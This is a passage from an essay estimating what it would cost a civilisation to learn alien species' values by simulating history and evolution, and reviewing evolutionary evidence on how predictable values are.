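To run the simulation, he imagines a computer with the mass of a large planet, which Robert Bradbury roughly estimated could perform 10⁴² operations per second. This looks cautious if we consider only the hardware, because Eric Drexler had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding its power supply and cooling, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. A block of these cubes 100 kilometres on each side would reach 10⁴², and a planet is far bigger than that.

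Cooling is a harder constraint. At room temperature, a computer must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit it erases. If every operation erased one bit, the planet-sized computer would produce about 3 × 10²¹ watts. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output, but to shed it at room temperature, the computer would need a radiator with about a hundred times the surface area of Jupiter. Circuits that avoid erasing bits could use a smaller radiator. The figure of 10⁴² therefore seems reasonable for a civilisation that can build around a planet as well as on it.

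On the corrected figures, this computer could replay human mental history in at most 15 millionths of a second. Bostrom estimated less than one millionth, but the difference hardly affects his argument. Even 10,000 replays would take no more than about 0.15 seconds.

This estimate covers only brains, because Bostrom expects the surrounding world to take little computing power to simulate. It also excludes the computing power needed once the simulated people build powerful computers of their own. He warns that simulating even one technologically mature civilisation might take a prohibitive amount of computing power. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that simulators could stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, or end them soon after they start to do so.

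Either remedy could spoil a study of what very advanced civilisations want. If Hanson is right that a young civilisation's wants are a poor guide to those of a very advanced one, the investigators most need to observe the advanced stage, which they may not have the resources to simulate.

### The cost of evolving a species

A replay of human history starts with human brains, so to find out what other species might want, the investigators would have to simulate evolution as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computation this would take in order to see whether engineers could create intelligent machines by imitating natural selection.

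Shulman and Bostrom count only creatures with nervous systems, which have existed for less than a billion years. Most of the neurons belong to insects. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at a time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, together they have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for other animals. Humans barely affect the total, since before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

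The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second. A Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many operations as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, while models that treat groups of neurons as units take 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple model. Simulating a billion years in one year also requires the program to run a billion times faster than real time.

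Shulman and Bostrom put the requirement at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year. The low end does not follow from their own figures. Their cheapest model takes one operation per neuron per second, and 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × 1 is 10³⁴, which is a thousand times higher. With that correction, the planet-sized computer would need the following times:

| What the program simulates | Operations in one run | One run | 10,000 runs |
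|---|---|---|---|
| Human mental history, low estimate | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 15 billionths of a second | 0.00015 seconds |
| Human mental history, high estimate | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 15 millionths of a second | 0.15 seconds |
| A billion years of nervous systems, neurons in groups | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 0.3 seconds | 53 minutes |
| The same, simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 minutes | 5 weeks |
| The same, Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4 days | 120 years |
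| The same, many compartments per neuron | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 100 years | 1 million years |

The high estimate for human history allows about a million operations per neuron per second, which is close to the Hodgkin–Huxley level. At that level of detail, simulating the evolution of nervous systems takes about 25 billion times as much computation as replaying human history. Simulating bodies, plants, microbes and weather would take more. Shulman and Bostrom think that demanding complete accuracy down to the smallest physical scale would make the amount of computation utterly infeasible.

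They also think engineers could evolve intelligence much more efficiently than nature did, perhaps by a factor of 10^5 and perhaps by 10^25. Much of natural evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, has little to do with intelligence. Engineers could leave out parasites and select creatures using intelligence tests of increasing difficulty.

A study of what species want could not use most of these savings, because creatures that evolved by passing tests might want little else. Parasites could also shape wants, if species that suffer from them come to dislike dirt or strangers. The investigators would have to keep much of what an engineer would call waste, at least until they had checked that it did not affect what the creatures wanted.

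Saad points to a way to populate a simulated society with less computation. Training agents by machine learning takes a lot of computation, but running them many times afterwards takes fairly little. A civilisation could train one set of agents and put them into every simulated history. The agents' wants would then come largely from their training, so the study could show how institutions and events change those wants, but not which wants evolution tends to produce.

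### Runs that produce nobody to ask

The table shows the resources a run needs, but a run may end without producing any creature that has a view about moons. The investigating civilisation cannot tell from its own past how often this will happen. Shulman and Bostrom contrast a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either universe, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because planets where intelligence did not evolve have no one to observe that fact. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observations can only be made where there are observers.

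Philosophers disagree about how much a civilisation can learn from its own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. One of them learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she should reason as if she were picked at random from everyone who was created. Everyone created after heads is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of those created after tails are, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that her existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she learns her room number, and learning it brings the odds back to even.

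Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of the universe where intelligence evolves easily by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any opposing evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from so little observation may seem objectionable. Self-sampling gives no such boost, so a civilisation that relies on it has to look for evidence that the selection effect would not have produced anyway.

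Other branches of the family tree provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. An intelligent species' own ancestors must have acquired whatever intelligence requires, but other lineages need not have. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have good memories and use tools, as do crows and elephants. Evolving clever animals from that ancestor was therefore probably not very hard, though the ancestor may already have had some lucky feature that made cleverness possible. Octopuses and crows also provide no evidence about how hard it is for clever animals to evolve into ones that build telescopes.

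Timing is another clue. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest takes 100. Most people fail. Among the few who succeed, each hard lock takes about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, regardless of difficulty. The time left at the end also tends to be about as long as one hard lock took.

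Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce humans and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If producing them had required many very hard steps, there would usually be less time left. Hanson calculates that with seven such steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did.

This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. If evolution needed three lucky steps, each might have had one chance in a thousand or one in 10³⁰⁰, and the successful planets would have much the same timetable. A study could therefore need a manageable number of runs or an impossibly large one. *The Observer World* (2026) puts the number of operations possible over the lifetime of the observable universe at about 10¹²¹. At the table's lowest figure for operations per run, that would be enough for about 3 × 10⁷⁹ evolutionary runs. If intelligence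 evolves on fewer than one planet in 10⁸⁰, a civilisation that used the whole observable universe as its computer could not expect to evolve even one other intelligent species by running complete histories.

If the steps to intelligence are only moderately hard, investigators can reach it in far fewer runs than if they simulated every history from the start. If there are three steps and each has one chance in a thousand, only one full run in a billion succeeds. But the investigators could save a run that passes the first step, start several thousand copies from that point with different random events, and do the same after the second step. They would then probably reach intelligence within some thousands of partial runs. However, all the resulting species would share ancestors, so a want they had in common might have arisen only once.

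If nothing intelligent evolves in the simulation, the investigators will not know whether intelligence is rare or their program lacks something that real planets have. They could not tell which from their own existence, since they would exist in either case.

### How much physics does a study need?

All these estimates assume that a simulator can leave out most of physics. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) calculates how much energy a simulation would need if it cannot, to test the hypothesis that humans live in one. He combines a limit on how much information a region of space can hold with the minimum energy needed to process each bit, and applies them to three cases.

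To simulate the whole visible universe down to the Planck length, about 10⁻³³ centimetres, a computer would have to store about 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits. Storing them would take about 10³⁰ times as much energy as the visible universe contains. Simulating the Earth alone at that resolution would take about 10⁷⁵ bits. To store those, a civilisation would have to convert a cluster of several hundred thousand stars entirely into energy, and it would need about as much energy again for every time step.

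Vazza's last case is a much coarser Earth, with a resolution just fine enough to agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos, which pass through the planet. The initial data would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but the simulation would run very slowly. Even on a tiny black hole, which Vazza treats as the fastest possible computer, one simulated second would take between about 1.3 million and 100 million years. (His paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds from which he derives it come to 1.3 million.) With much longer time steps, equal to the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, a simulated second could still take up to about three hours, which would be hopelessly slow for simulating a billion years of evolution.

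Bostrom replies that such calculations are beside the point, because a simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to those inside it. Some computer games already generate parts of their world only when a player goes there, and he expects superintelligent AI to perfect the technique. A preprint with almost the same title as Vazza's paper, *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe*, is inspired by biology and likewise proposes a simulation driven by events and observers, which would need far less computing.

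Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In an accompanying essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that his conclusions are probably correct for the cases he chose, but say a simulator has to reproduce experience, not the whole of physics. Vazza had allowed that a simulation of one mind might escape his limits, but said that a world shared by many minds would quickly grow into a demanding model of the planet once they began doing experiments. Edge and Brown call the second claim an assertion rather than an argument. Vazza (2026) replied on social media that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

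A study of wants needs less detail than Vazza's cases and more than Bostrom's. High-energy neutrinos are unlikely to affect what the Tarn want, at least until the Tarn build a detector. But if the programmers add a famine because it seemed plausible, the surviving Tarn will be those best suited to the programmers' idea of a famine, even if none of them notices anything odd. Bostrom also suggests that simulators could repair errors by editing the brains of anyone who noticed an anomaly, but Tarn with edited brains are poor evidence of what other Tarn want.

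The investigators usually need only typical histories, not exact ones. To estimate how often hoarders would leave moons bare, their program must produce mutations, droughts and plagues at realistic rates and with realistic effects, but it doesn't have to reproduce the particular mutation that occurred in a particular burrow. Vazza's limits would seriously hinder anyone who wanted to recreate the real Tarn and their planet particle by particle, but if the Tarn are out of reach, nobody has the data to start such a run anyway.

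### Asking instead of replaying

Investigators could also skip the history and put a question directly to a model of a distant agent, as in the hypothetical message from Bostrom's 2014 paper. Like porous values, the message was a fallback for an AI that might end up with the wrong values. In the original version of this fallback, the AI would copy whatever alien superintelligences build. This requires a good measure of similarity, because simple physical measurements might rate a cylinder with a large human's size and mass as a better copy of that human than a small human is.

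The message avoids this problem because it is instead a request for instructions, in the form of a program that the AI on Earth could run. Bostrom imagines the message on a screen in front of the distant superintelligence, though nobody ever sends it. Because the reply is a program, the superintelligence does the hard work of expressing its values precisely. An investigating civilisation could use the same method to ask about moons.

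The method requires the AI to recognise superintelligent agents within its own model of the world, and the designers have to specify how to do this before they know what that model will look like. They must define where a question would enter such an agent and what would count as its answer. They must also define exactly what it means for an agent to respond to a message it never received. Without that definition, the AI could consult only the very few agents that actually receive such a message.

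The AI would then have to choose which agents to consult and combine their replies. Bostrom suggests keeping the programs these agents supply in secure compartments and letting the programs negotiate a joint proposal. The AI would also have to identify which agents arose independently, to avoid rewarding agents that copy themselves.

A simpler variation removes the imaginary message. The AI would look for real "beacons", distinctive objects that distant superintelligences built because they expected someone to look for them. But the builders would know little about who was looking, and might waste resources competing to build more beacons.

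Even a clear answer might not show what the species wants. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might send a program that carries out the considered wishes of the species that built it, or one that carries out the superintelligence's own. Investigators who wanted to know about the Tarn would have to work out which kind of program they had received.

Questioning could take very little computation. A human-like brain that runs at 10¹⁷ operations per second could think about a question for a thousand years in about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. The planet-sized computer could run about 300 trillion such sessions every second. A superintelligence would need more operations, by an unknown amount. Most of the difficulty is in getting an accurate model to question. If the investigators have to simulate the evolution of thousands of species to get that model, they still need the computation for an evolutionary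 study.

### Agreement without nested simulations

In stories about acausal trade, two civilisations often simulate each other. The investigators might, for example, decide to leave a moon bare if the Tarn do something for them in return, while the Tarn make the same kind of conditional decision. To predict the Tarn, the investigators would simulate them, but the simulated Tarn would be simulating the investigators, who would be simulating the Tarn, and so on. If each simulation has to be complete, neither side ever gets an answer.

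This is the wrong picture of how such an agreement would work, because civilisations can reason about each other without running copies of each other. A result known as Payor's lemma shows how the reasoning can come to an end. Let x stand for "both civilisations keep the deal", and let □x stand for "there is a proof of x". Suppose that each civilisation adopts the policy of keeping the deal if there is a proof that □x implies x. In other words, each keeps the deal if it can establish that a proof of mutual cooperation would be enough to bring it about. If both civilisations can prove that they both have this policy, the argument takes six steps:

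1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well, as a matter of logic.
2. Anyone with a proof of x could therefore extend it into a proof that □x implies x.
3. Given the two policies, a proof that □x implies x leads both civilisations to keep the deal, which makes x true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together show that □x implies x.
5. There is now a proof that □x implies x, namely the argument so far.
6. By their policies, both civilisations keep the deal.

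The proof is short no matter how complicated the two civilisations are, and neither has to simulate the other. But each must know the other's policy, which is a fact about what type of agent the other is.

Dealing with one partner at a time is also inefficient. A civilisation could instead work out which norms agents of many types would accept and follow those, giving many of them reason to reward it at once. Respect for boundaries is a plausible example. Cells have membranes, families have fences and states have borders, and very different agents may want others to get their consent before crossing. A civilisation could reach this conclusion by thinking about what separate agents need, much as moral philosophers do.

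This is a good objection to nested simulation as a way of making deals, but it is much weaker against simulation as a way of collecting facts, because there is no endless nesting if a study of the Tarn stops before they start simulating anyone. Wants that depend on a species' particular history are also hard to work out by abstract reasoning. Such reasoning might show that the Tarn would object if strangers landed on their planet without permission, but not whether they would object to a landing on a lifeless moon.

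### Which method is enough?

Investigators who want only a norm that very different agents could accept may not need a simulation. If they have a reliable model of a particular Tarn, or of a superintelligence that represents the Tarn, they can query the model about a moon its subject has never considered, without replaying the subject's past. If they know the species but suspect that its view of moons is an accident of politics, they should simulate variations of its history, which takes little computation for a planet-sized computer.

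Evolving species from scratch is worth the resources mainly when the investigators want to know how common a value is among all evolved species and have too few real species to compare. It is feasible only if intelligence is not extraordinarily rare.

The investigators can avoid many runs by deciding beforehand what they would do with the answer. Suppose they would leave the moon bare if at least a tenth of evolved species wanted them to. If about half the species in the first hundred runs want it bare, and the investigators trust their program and their weights, they can stop there. The other 9,900 runs would make the figure more precise but almost certainly wouldn't change the decision.

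## How predictable are the values that evolution produces?

An investigating civilisation would need to simulate only one food-storing species if evolution gave all such species the same wants. If wants depended mostly on accidents, even a million runs would yield only a list of possible wants and how often each arose. Biologists have argued for decades about whether evolution repeats itself, and they can now draw on experiments with microbes, computer programs and simulated robots. They have much less evidence about wants than about bodies and genes, and most of the evidence about wants comes from one species.

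### From one civilisation to many

Oesterheld suggests two ways to learn about the values of unseen species, surveying humans and modelling the processes that generate values. Surveying humans is easier to start, but few of them are relevant, because he wants to know about agents who would accept his argument for cooperating with distant strangers, and few humans have heard it. He therefore looks at groups who might accept it. In a survey of philosophers, answers to Newcomb's problem correlated only weakly with other views, at most about 0.15. On the forum LessWrong, members who give the evidential answer outnumber those who give the causal one by about ten to one. They are also overwhelmingly liberal and care more about animals than most people in Western industrialised countries do. But these may be the traits of early adopters. Oesterheld compares them to the computer users of 1970, who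 needed unusual technical skills and soon became a small minority of users.

The main weakness of surveying humans is that even a sample of all eight billion would contain only one civilisation. Oesterheld would therefore also ask whether evolution tends to produce each human value elsewhere. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph divide morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which gives one list of values to consider. Care for the young should be common wherever the young are helpless. Sanctity is harder to judge. It might have grown out of avoiding infection, in which case any species with parasites could have something like it, or it might come from the particular history of human religion.

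Anyone who already knows what humans are like can invent an evolutionary story for either answer. The forum post *Alien Axiology*, for example, argues that most intelligent aliens will be humanoid because walking upright uses the fewest limbs and saves energy for the brain. But walking on two legs doesn't make an animal humanoid, as ostriches show. A story is more credible when it predicts something its author did not know. If concern for sanctity evolved from avoiding infection, species with few parasites should care less about purity, and a civilisation with many real or simulated species could check whether they do.

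Starting with human values also leaves out any value that no human holds, and Oesterheld says investigators will need some other way to think of those. His own firm predictions are modest. He says that aliens will care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, and that many of them probably care about satisfying the preferences of some others, such as innocent parties who can return a favour.

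### Running evolution again

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some early point and letting it run again, an experiment he thought nobody could do. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* (2024) explains that his argument drew on the fossils of the Burgess Shale, which include sea animals with body plans unlike any alive today. Most of these early forms went extinct, and the animals we know descend from the survivors. Gould thought that different survivors would have led to a different living world, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again even in a million replays.

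Biologists have since replayed evolution on a small scale. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) describe this work in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* and note that Gould used "contingency" in two ways. Sometimes he meant that identical starting points can lead to different outcomes, and sometimes that an outcome depends on particular earlier events. Both would be a problem for a civilisation studying the Tarn. Two simulations of the same planet could produce different burrowers, and a small error about the planet could change what most simulations produce.

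The longest experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes how someone moves 1% of each population every day to a fresh flask of broth, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.7 generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample, which it can later revive. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

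The twelve populations evolved alike in most respects. All of them grow faster than their ancestor, have larger cells and are much fitter in the broth. Useful mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, though they rarely changed the same letter of DNA. But half the populations came to mutate much faster than the others, and several split into lineages that live side by side.

One population diverged sharply from the other eleven. After about 31,500 generations, it began to eat the citrate in the broth, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present, and its numbers rose several-fold. The others had still not begun to eat citrate at 65,000 generations. Either the change came from a single, extremely rare mutation, or earlier mutations had made it possible for an ordinary one to cause it.

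To find out, Blount and his colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in that population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times. Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli* reprints the summary of the original paper, which reports no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. If each of those cells had the same chance of acquiring the ability, that chance was very probably below one in five trillion. Citrate-eaters appeared again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. Even then, National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports only a handful among 40 trillion cells tested. Some earlier mutation had evidently made the ability easier to acquire.

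Timing also mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use evolved so late and only once. They found that it would have helped the original strain slightly, but in the early years, mutations that improved growth on glucose spread so quickly that a rare citrate-eater could not compete. Those mutations also made eating citrate harmful until further changes made it slightly useful again. By then, the competition had eased enough for weak citrate-eaters to survive and improve.

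In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute the usual reading of this result. Their group had earlier selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They had concluded that the conditions of Lenski's experiment made citrate-eaters rare in his flasks. Blount and colleagues reply that such mutants appear only under prolonged, intense selection focused on citrate. The two findings are compatible, because an outcome that is rare under weak selection can be common under strong selection. A simulation study therefore needs realistic strengths of selection as well as the right list of pressures.

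Twelve populations are also too few to estimate precisely how common an outcome is. With one success in twelve, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.2% to 38%.

Digital organisms allow more replays. In the software platform Avida, short computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded such programs with extra time for performing logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which checks whether two inputs are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in 50 other populations where it was the only operation rewarded. In the successful populations, it had evolved from simpler operations by many different routes, sometimes through mutations that were harmful when they arose.

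Simulations of how wants evolve could miss a common want by leaving out a small evolutionary advantage. Suppose concern for strangers arises on half of all real planets, and tends to grow out of a minor habit such as tolerating neighbours at a waterhole. If the programmers leave out the advantage of tolerance, that concern might never appear in their simulations.

Across 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species, Blount and colleagues found that populations that start out alike usually evolve in the same broad direction, and resemble each other more in overall fitness than in the traits and genes behind it. Selection can also erase some past differences. Researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations, started three new populations from each clone, and fed them maltose instead of glucose. The clones differed greatly in how well they grew at first, but after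 1,000 generations their descendants were much more alike. Selection seems to erase differences less completely the longer populations have evolved apart.

Evolution can be both repeatable and contingent. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports both in starving bacteria. Each mutation may be useful only after another has occurred, yet many populations may still acquire the same ones. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, argues that chance mutations can lead to fairly predictable results at higher levels. Whether the Tarn are predictable therefore depends on how finely the investigators describe them. The investigators may safely predict that burrowers on a planet with long winters store food, but the rules in the Tarn's granary accounts could be an accident.

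Blount and colleagues also found that populations that perform equally well in the environment where they evolved often perform differently in a new one, because selection never acted on their performance there. This finding is more worrying for a study of far values. Two hoarding species might agree about theft, which their ancestors dealt with every winter, but disagree about what to do with moons, which none of their ancestors could reach.

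### When does selection favour helping?

Altruism is the best-studied case of evolution producing something like a value. In biology, the word means behaviour that reduces an individual's own reproduction and increases someone else's. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such behaviour should spread. His rule is

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the altruist, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their genetic relatedness, which is 1 for clones and 0 for individuals no more alike than random members of the population. A gene for helping can spread even though it harms its carrier, if enough of the benefit goes to others who carry the same gene.

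In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule with simulated robots. In each group, eight small robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward worth *c*, or give it up so that the other seven equally shared a reward worth *b*. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connection strengths in a small neural network that determined how it steered and whether it shared. The researchers controlled relatedness by filling groups with different mixtures of clones.

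Suppose keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it gives the others 3 points in total. In a group made up of three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third, on average a quarter of a robot's companions are its own clones. If it shares, its clones can expect 0.75 points, which is less than the 1 point it gives up. Sharing should therefore die out. The rule gives the following predictions for the five kinds of group:

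| Clones in a group of eight | Relatedness | *rb* − *c*, if *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots placed at random | 0 | −1 | Sharing dies out |
| 3, 3 and 2 | about 0.25 | about −0.25 | Sharing dies out |
| 6, 1 and 1 | about 0.54 | about 0.6 | Sharing spreads |
| 7 and 1 | about 0.75 | about 1.25 | Sharing spreads |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | Sharing spreads |

Waibel and colleagues combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 separate populations for each combination. Each population had 1,600 robots and evolved for 500 generations. Every group foraged for ten one-minute trials per generation, for a total of about 950 years of simulated foraging. Sharing became common when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare when *r* was smaller. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing, even when keeping an item was worth only a hundredth of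 what sharing it would have given the others.

Hamilton's rule predicted this even though the robots' genetics didn't fit the assumptions behind it. Hamilton's derivation assumes that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently of each other. In two of the robot treatments, more than 40% of the mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and nearly 60% had effects that depended on another gene. A civilisation might therefore be able to predict some social behaviour without knowing an alien species' genetics, provided that it knows who lives with whom and what helpers lose by helping.

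The least predictable populations were those in which *r* equalled *c*/*b*, so that sharing and keeping were equally good for a robot's genes. Average sharing stayed near its starting point of one half, but individual populations drifted apart until they differed from each other more than eleven times as much as populations in the other treatments did. Opinions about lifeless moons may also have been free to drift. Such opinions can hardly have affected how many young a Tarn's ancestors raised, so selection would not have pushed them in any direction. They could still be predictable if they follow from something selection did shape, such as a strong sense of property.

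An important limit of the experiment is that the designers gave the robots a neuron that switched sharing on or off, so selection only had to favour one of two existing options. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) describes a similar experiment in which robots could push small items alone or join others to push large ones. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small items, while related robots helped each other with the large ones to their own disadvantage.

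Harder forms of cooperation may not evolve even when they would be beneficial. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) began with populations of 100 robots that had no memory. Over 500 generations, robots paired with clones evolved to help them, while robots paired with strangers evolved to help less often than they would have by chance. When robots could respond to how a partner had behaved, returning favours still did not evolve, because it required many mutations that were of no use separately. Game theory alone would have predicted reciprocity. Humans did evolve it, but a civilisation that worked out alien values from game theory could easily overestimate how many species return favours.

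### What separate lineages have in common

Laboratory experiments cover decades at most, but natural experiments can run much longer, although without controls. On the large islands of the Caribbean, small lizards called anoles have evolved into similar sets of species. Those that live near the ground have long legs, while those that live on twigs have short legs and tails. In 1998, Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed that twig lizards are usually more closely related to the ground or treetop lizards of their own island than to the twig lizards of other islands, which means that the same types evolved repeatedly.

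Such cases persuaded the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." In *Evolution* (2010), he points out that archaea and bacteria, two very different groups of microbes, separately adapted to extreme heat and salt in similar ways. He suggests that this could make microbes on other worlds unexpectedly predictable. A water-saving form of photosynthesis has also evolved many times in plants in dry places, and *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026) reviews other chemical traits that plants evolved repeatedly.

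Blount and colleagues answer with cases where nothing similar evolved. Elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the human lineage each evolved once. Before humans arrived, New Zealand's only land mammals were bats, and its birds, giant snails and giant insects looked unlike any other fauna on Earth. Two animals can also fill the same role by different means. A woodpecker digs grubs out of wood with its beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its teeth and a long, thin finger.

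Lists of examples for and against convergence cannot show how often it happens. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many predators faced the same conditions without evolving them. An investigating civilisation could estimate the frequency better by recording every species or simulated history that met the relevant conditions, including those in which the expected want never appeared.

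The clearest pattern is that close relatives converge more often than distant ones, partly because they share genes and ways of developing. This weakens the case for extrapolating from humans to all evolved species, and it fits Richard Ngo's expectation that a science of civilisations would predict human-like species best. Researchers now mostly ask when evolution repeats itself, rather than whether it does. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026), for example, identifies ecology as the driver in one group of fish.

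Some biologists think that natural selection limits what aliens can be like, whatever their chemistry. *Darwin's aliens* (Levin, Scott and colleagues, 2019) argues that only selection could produce complex living things. On Earth, complexity grew through a series of mergers. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and some insects into colonies whose workers do not breed. Each merger needed something to stop its members from competing, such as the close relatedness of cells that descend from one fertilised egg. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads among clones, whose relatedness (*r*) is 1, whenever it increases the recipient's reproduction by more than it reduces the helper's. Levin and colleagues therefore expect complex aliens to be made of parts within parts, with aligned interests at each level. This prediction covers how an alien's cells treat each other, but not how one alien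 treats another.

Arik Kershenbaum's *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) extends this reasoning from bodies to behaviour. Any animal that moves, avoids predators and competes for food faces some of the same problems everywhere, because they come from physics and competition. Sound and light travel in predictable ways, which limits how animals can communicate, and living in groups has costs and benefits on any planet. This reasoning is strongest when it predicts functions. It might show that a social species needs some way to deal with cheats, but not whether that species would feel anger, shame or nothing.

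### Morals in sixty societies

Human cultures offer a more direct test, because people can say what they approve of. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, began with the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory and biology to predict that people would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting others' property. They searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages showing whether people approved or disapproved of each.

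Of the 962 such judgements found, 961 were approving. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft when it showed that the thief was not afraid of others, so even that case involved approval of bravery.

Curry and colleagues derived the seven behaviours from a theory before checking the record, so their result is better evidence than a story made up to fit a known custom. But the 60 societies are not independent cases. Although the sample was designed to reduce the effects of borrowing and shared history, every society in it consists of humans, who inherited the same kind of brain. In terms of the earlier example of forty food-storing species, the societies all descend from one ancestor, so an accident in human evolution would appear in all of them.

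The study also counted the judgements that ethnographers recorded, so a society whose ethnographers didn't mention property neither supports nor contradicts the theory. Even societies that agree on a list of values rank them differently. One may put loyalty to family above fairness to strangers, while another does the reverse.

If the theory is right, investigators could use it to predict how alien morals vary. A species that never meets its relatives has no reason to value helping family. One that lives alone has no group to be loyal to, and one without contests over rank has nobody to defer to. The Tarn, who store food together, should care about sharing it fairly and respecting what is stored. But all seven behaviours concern dealings among individuals who live together, so a species could approve of all of them without having any opinion about a distant moon.

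### Is human-like intelligence a destination?

Conway Morris's argument would help investigators most if evolution tended to produce minds like ours. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver argues in *Paleontological Tests* (2008) that it doesn't. He treats continents isolated for tens of millions of years, such as Australia and South America, as separate experiments, and none produced a species that could build a radio telescope. He argues that people see a trend towards big brains because they trace the history of life backwards from a big-brained species, just as an elephant could trace a trend towards long noses.

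The continents are weaker evidence than they look. If each of five isolated continents had a 10% chance of producing telescope-builders, there would still be a 59% chance that none of them did. At that rate, a planet with many such continents and a billion years would have good prospects of producing them. Lineweaver's case does show that mammals or birds isolated on a continent for fifty million years do not usually evolve human-like intelligence.

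Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare*, use the dates of transitions such as the origin of life, the first complex cells and the arrival of intelligence to estimate how long such transitions take on average. They treat each transition as a chance event, begin with a wide range of possible average waiting times, and see which ones fit the fossil record, given that observers can exist only where every transition has already happened. They conclude that the expected waiting times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

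That conclusion depends largely on the initial range, because the fossil record can provide evidence that steps were not easy but little evidence of whether they were hard or nearly impossible, as in Hanson's example of the locks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that very conservative starting assumptions would reverse their result. Evidence that some transitions happened more than once, or another explanation for the long delays, would also reverse it.

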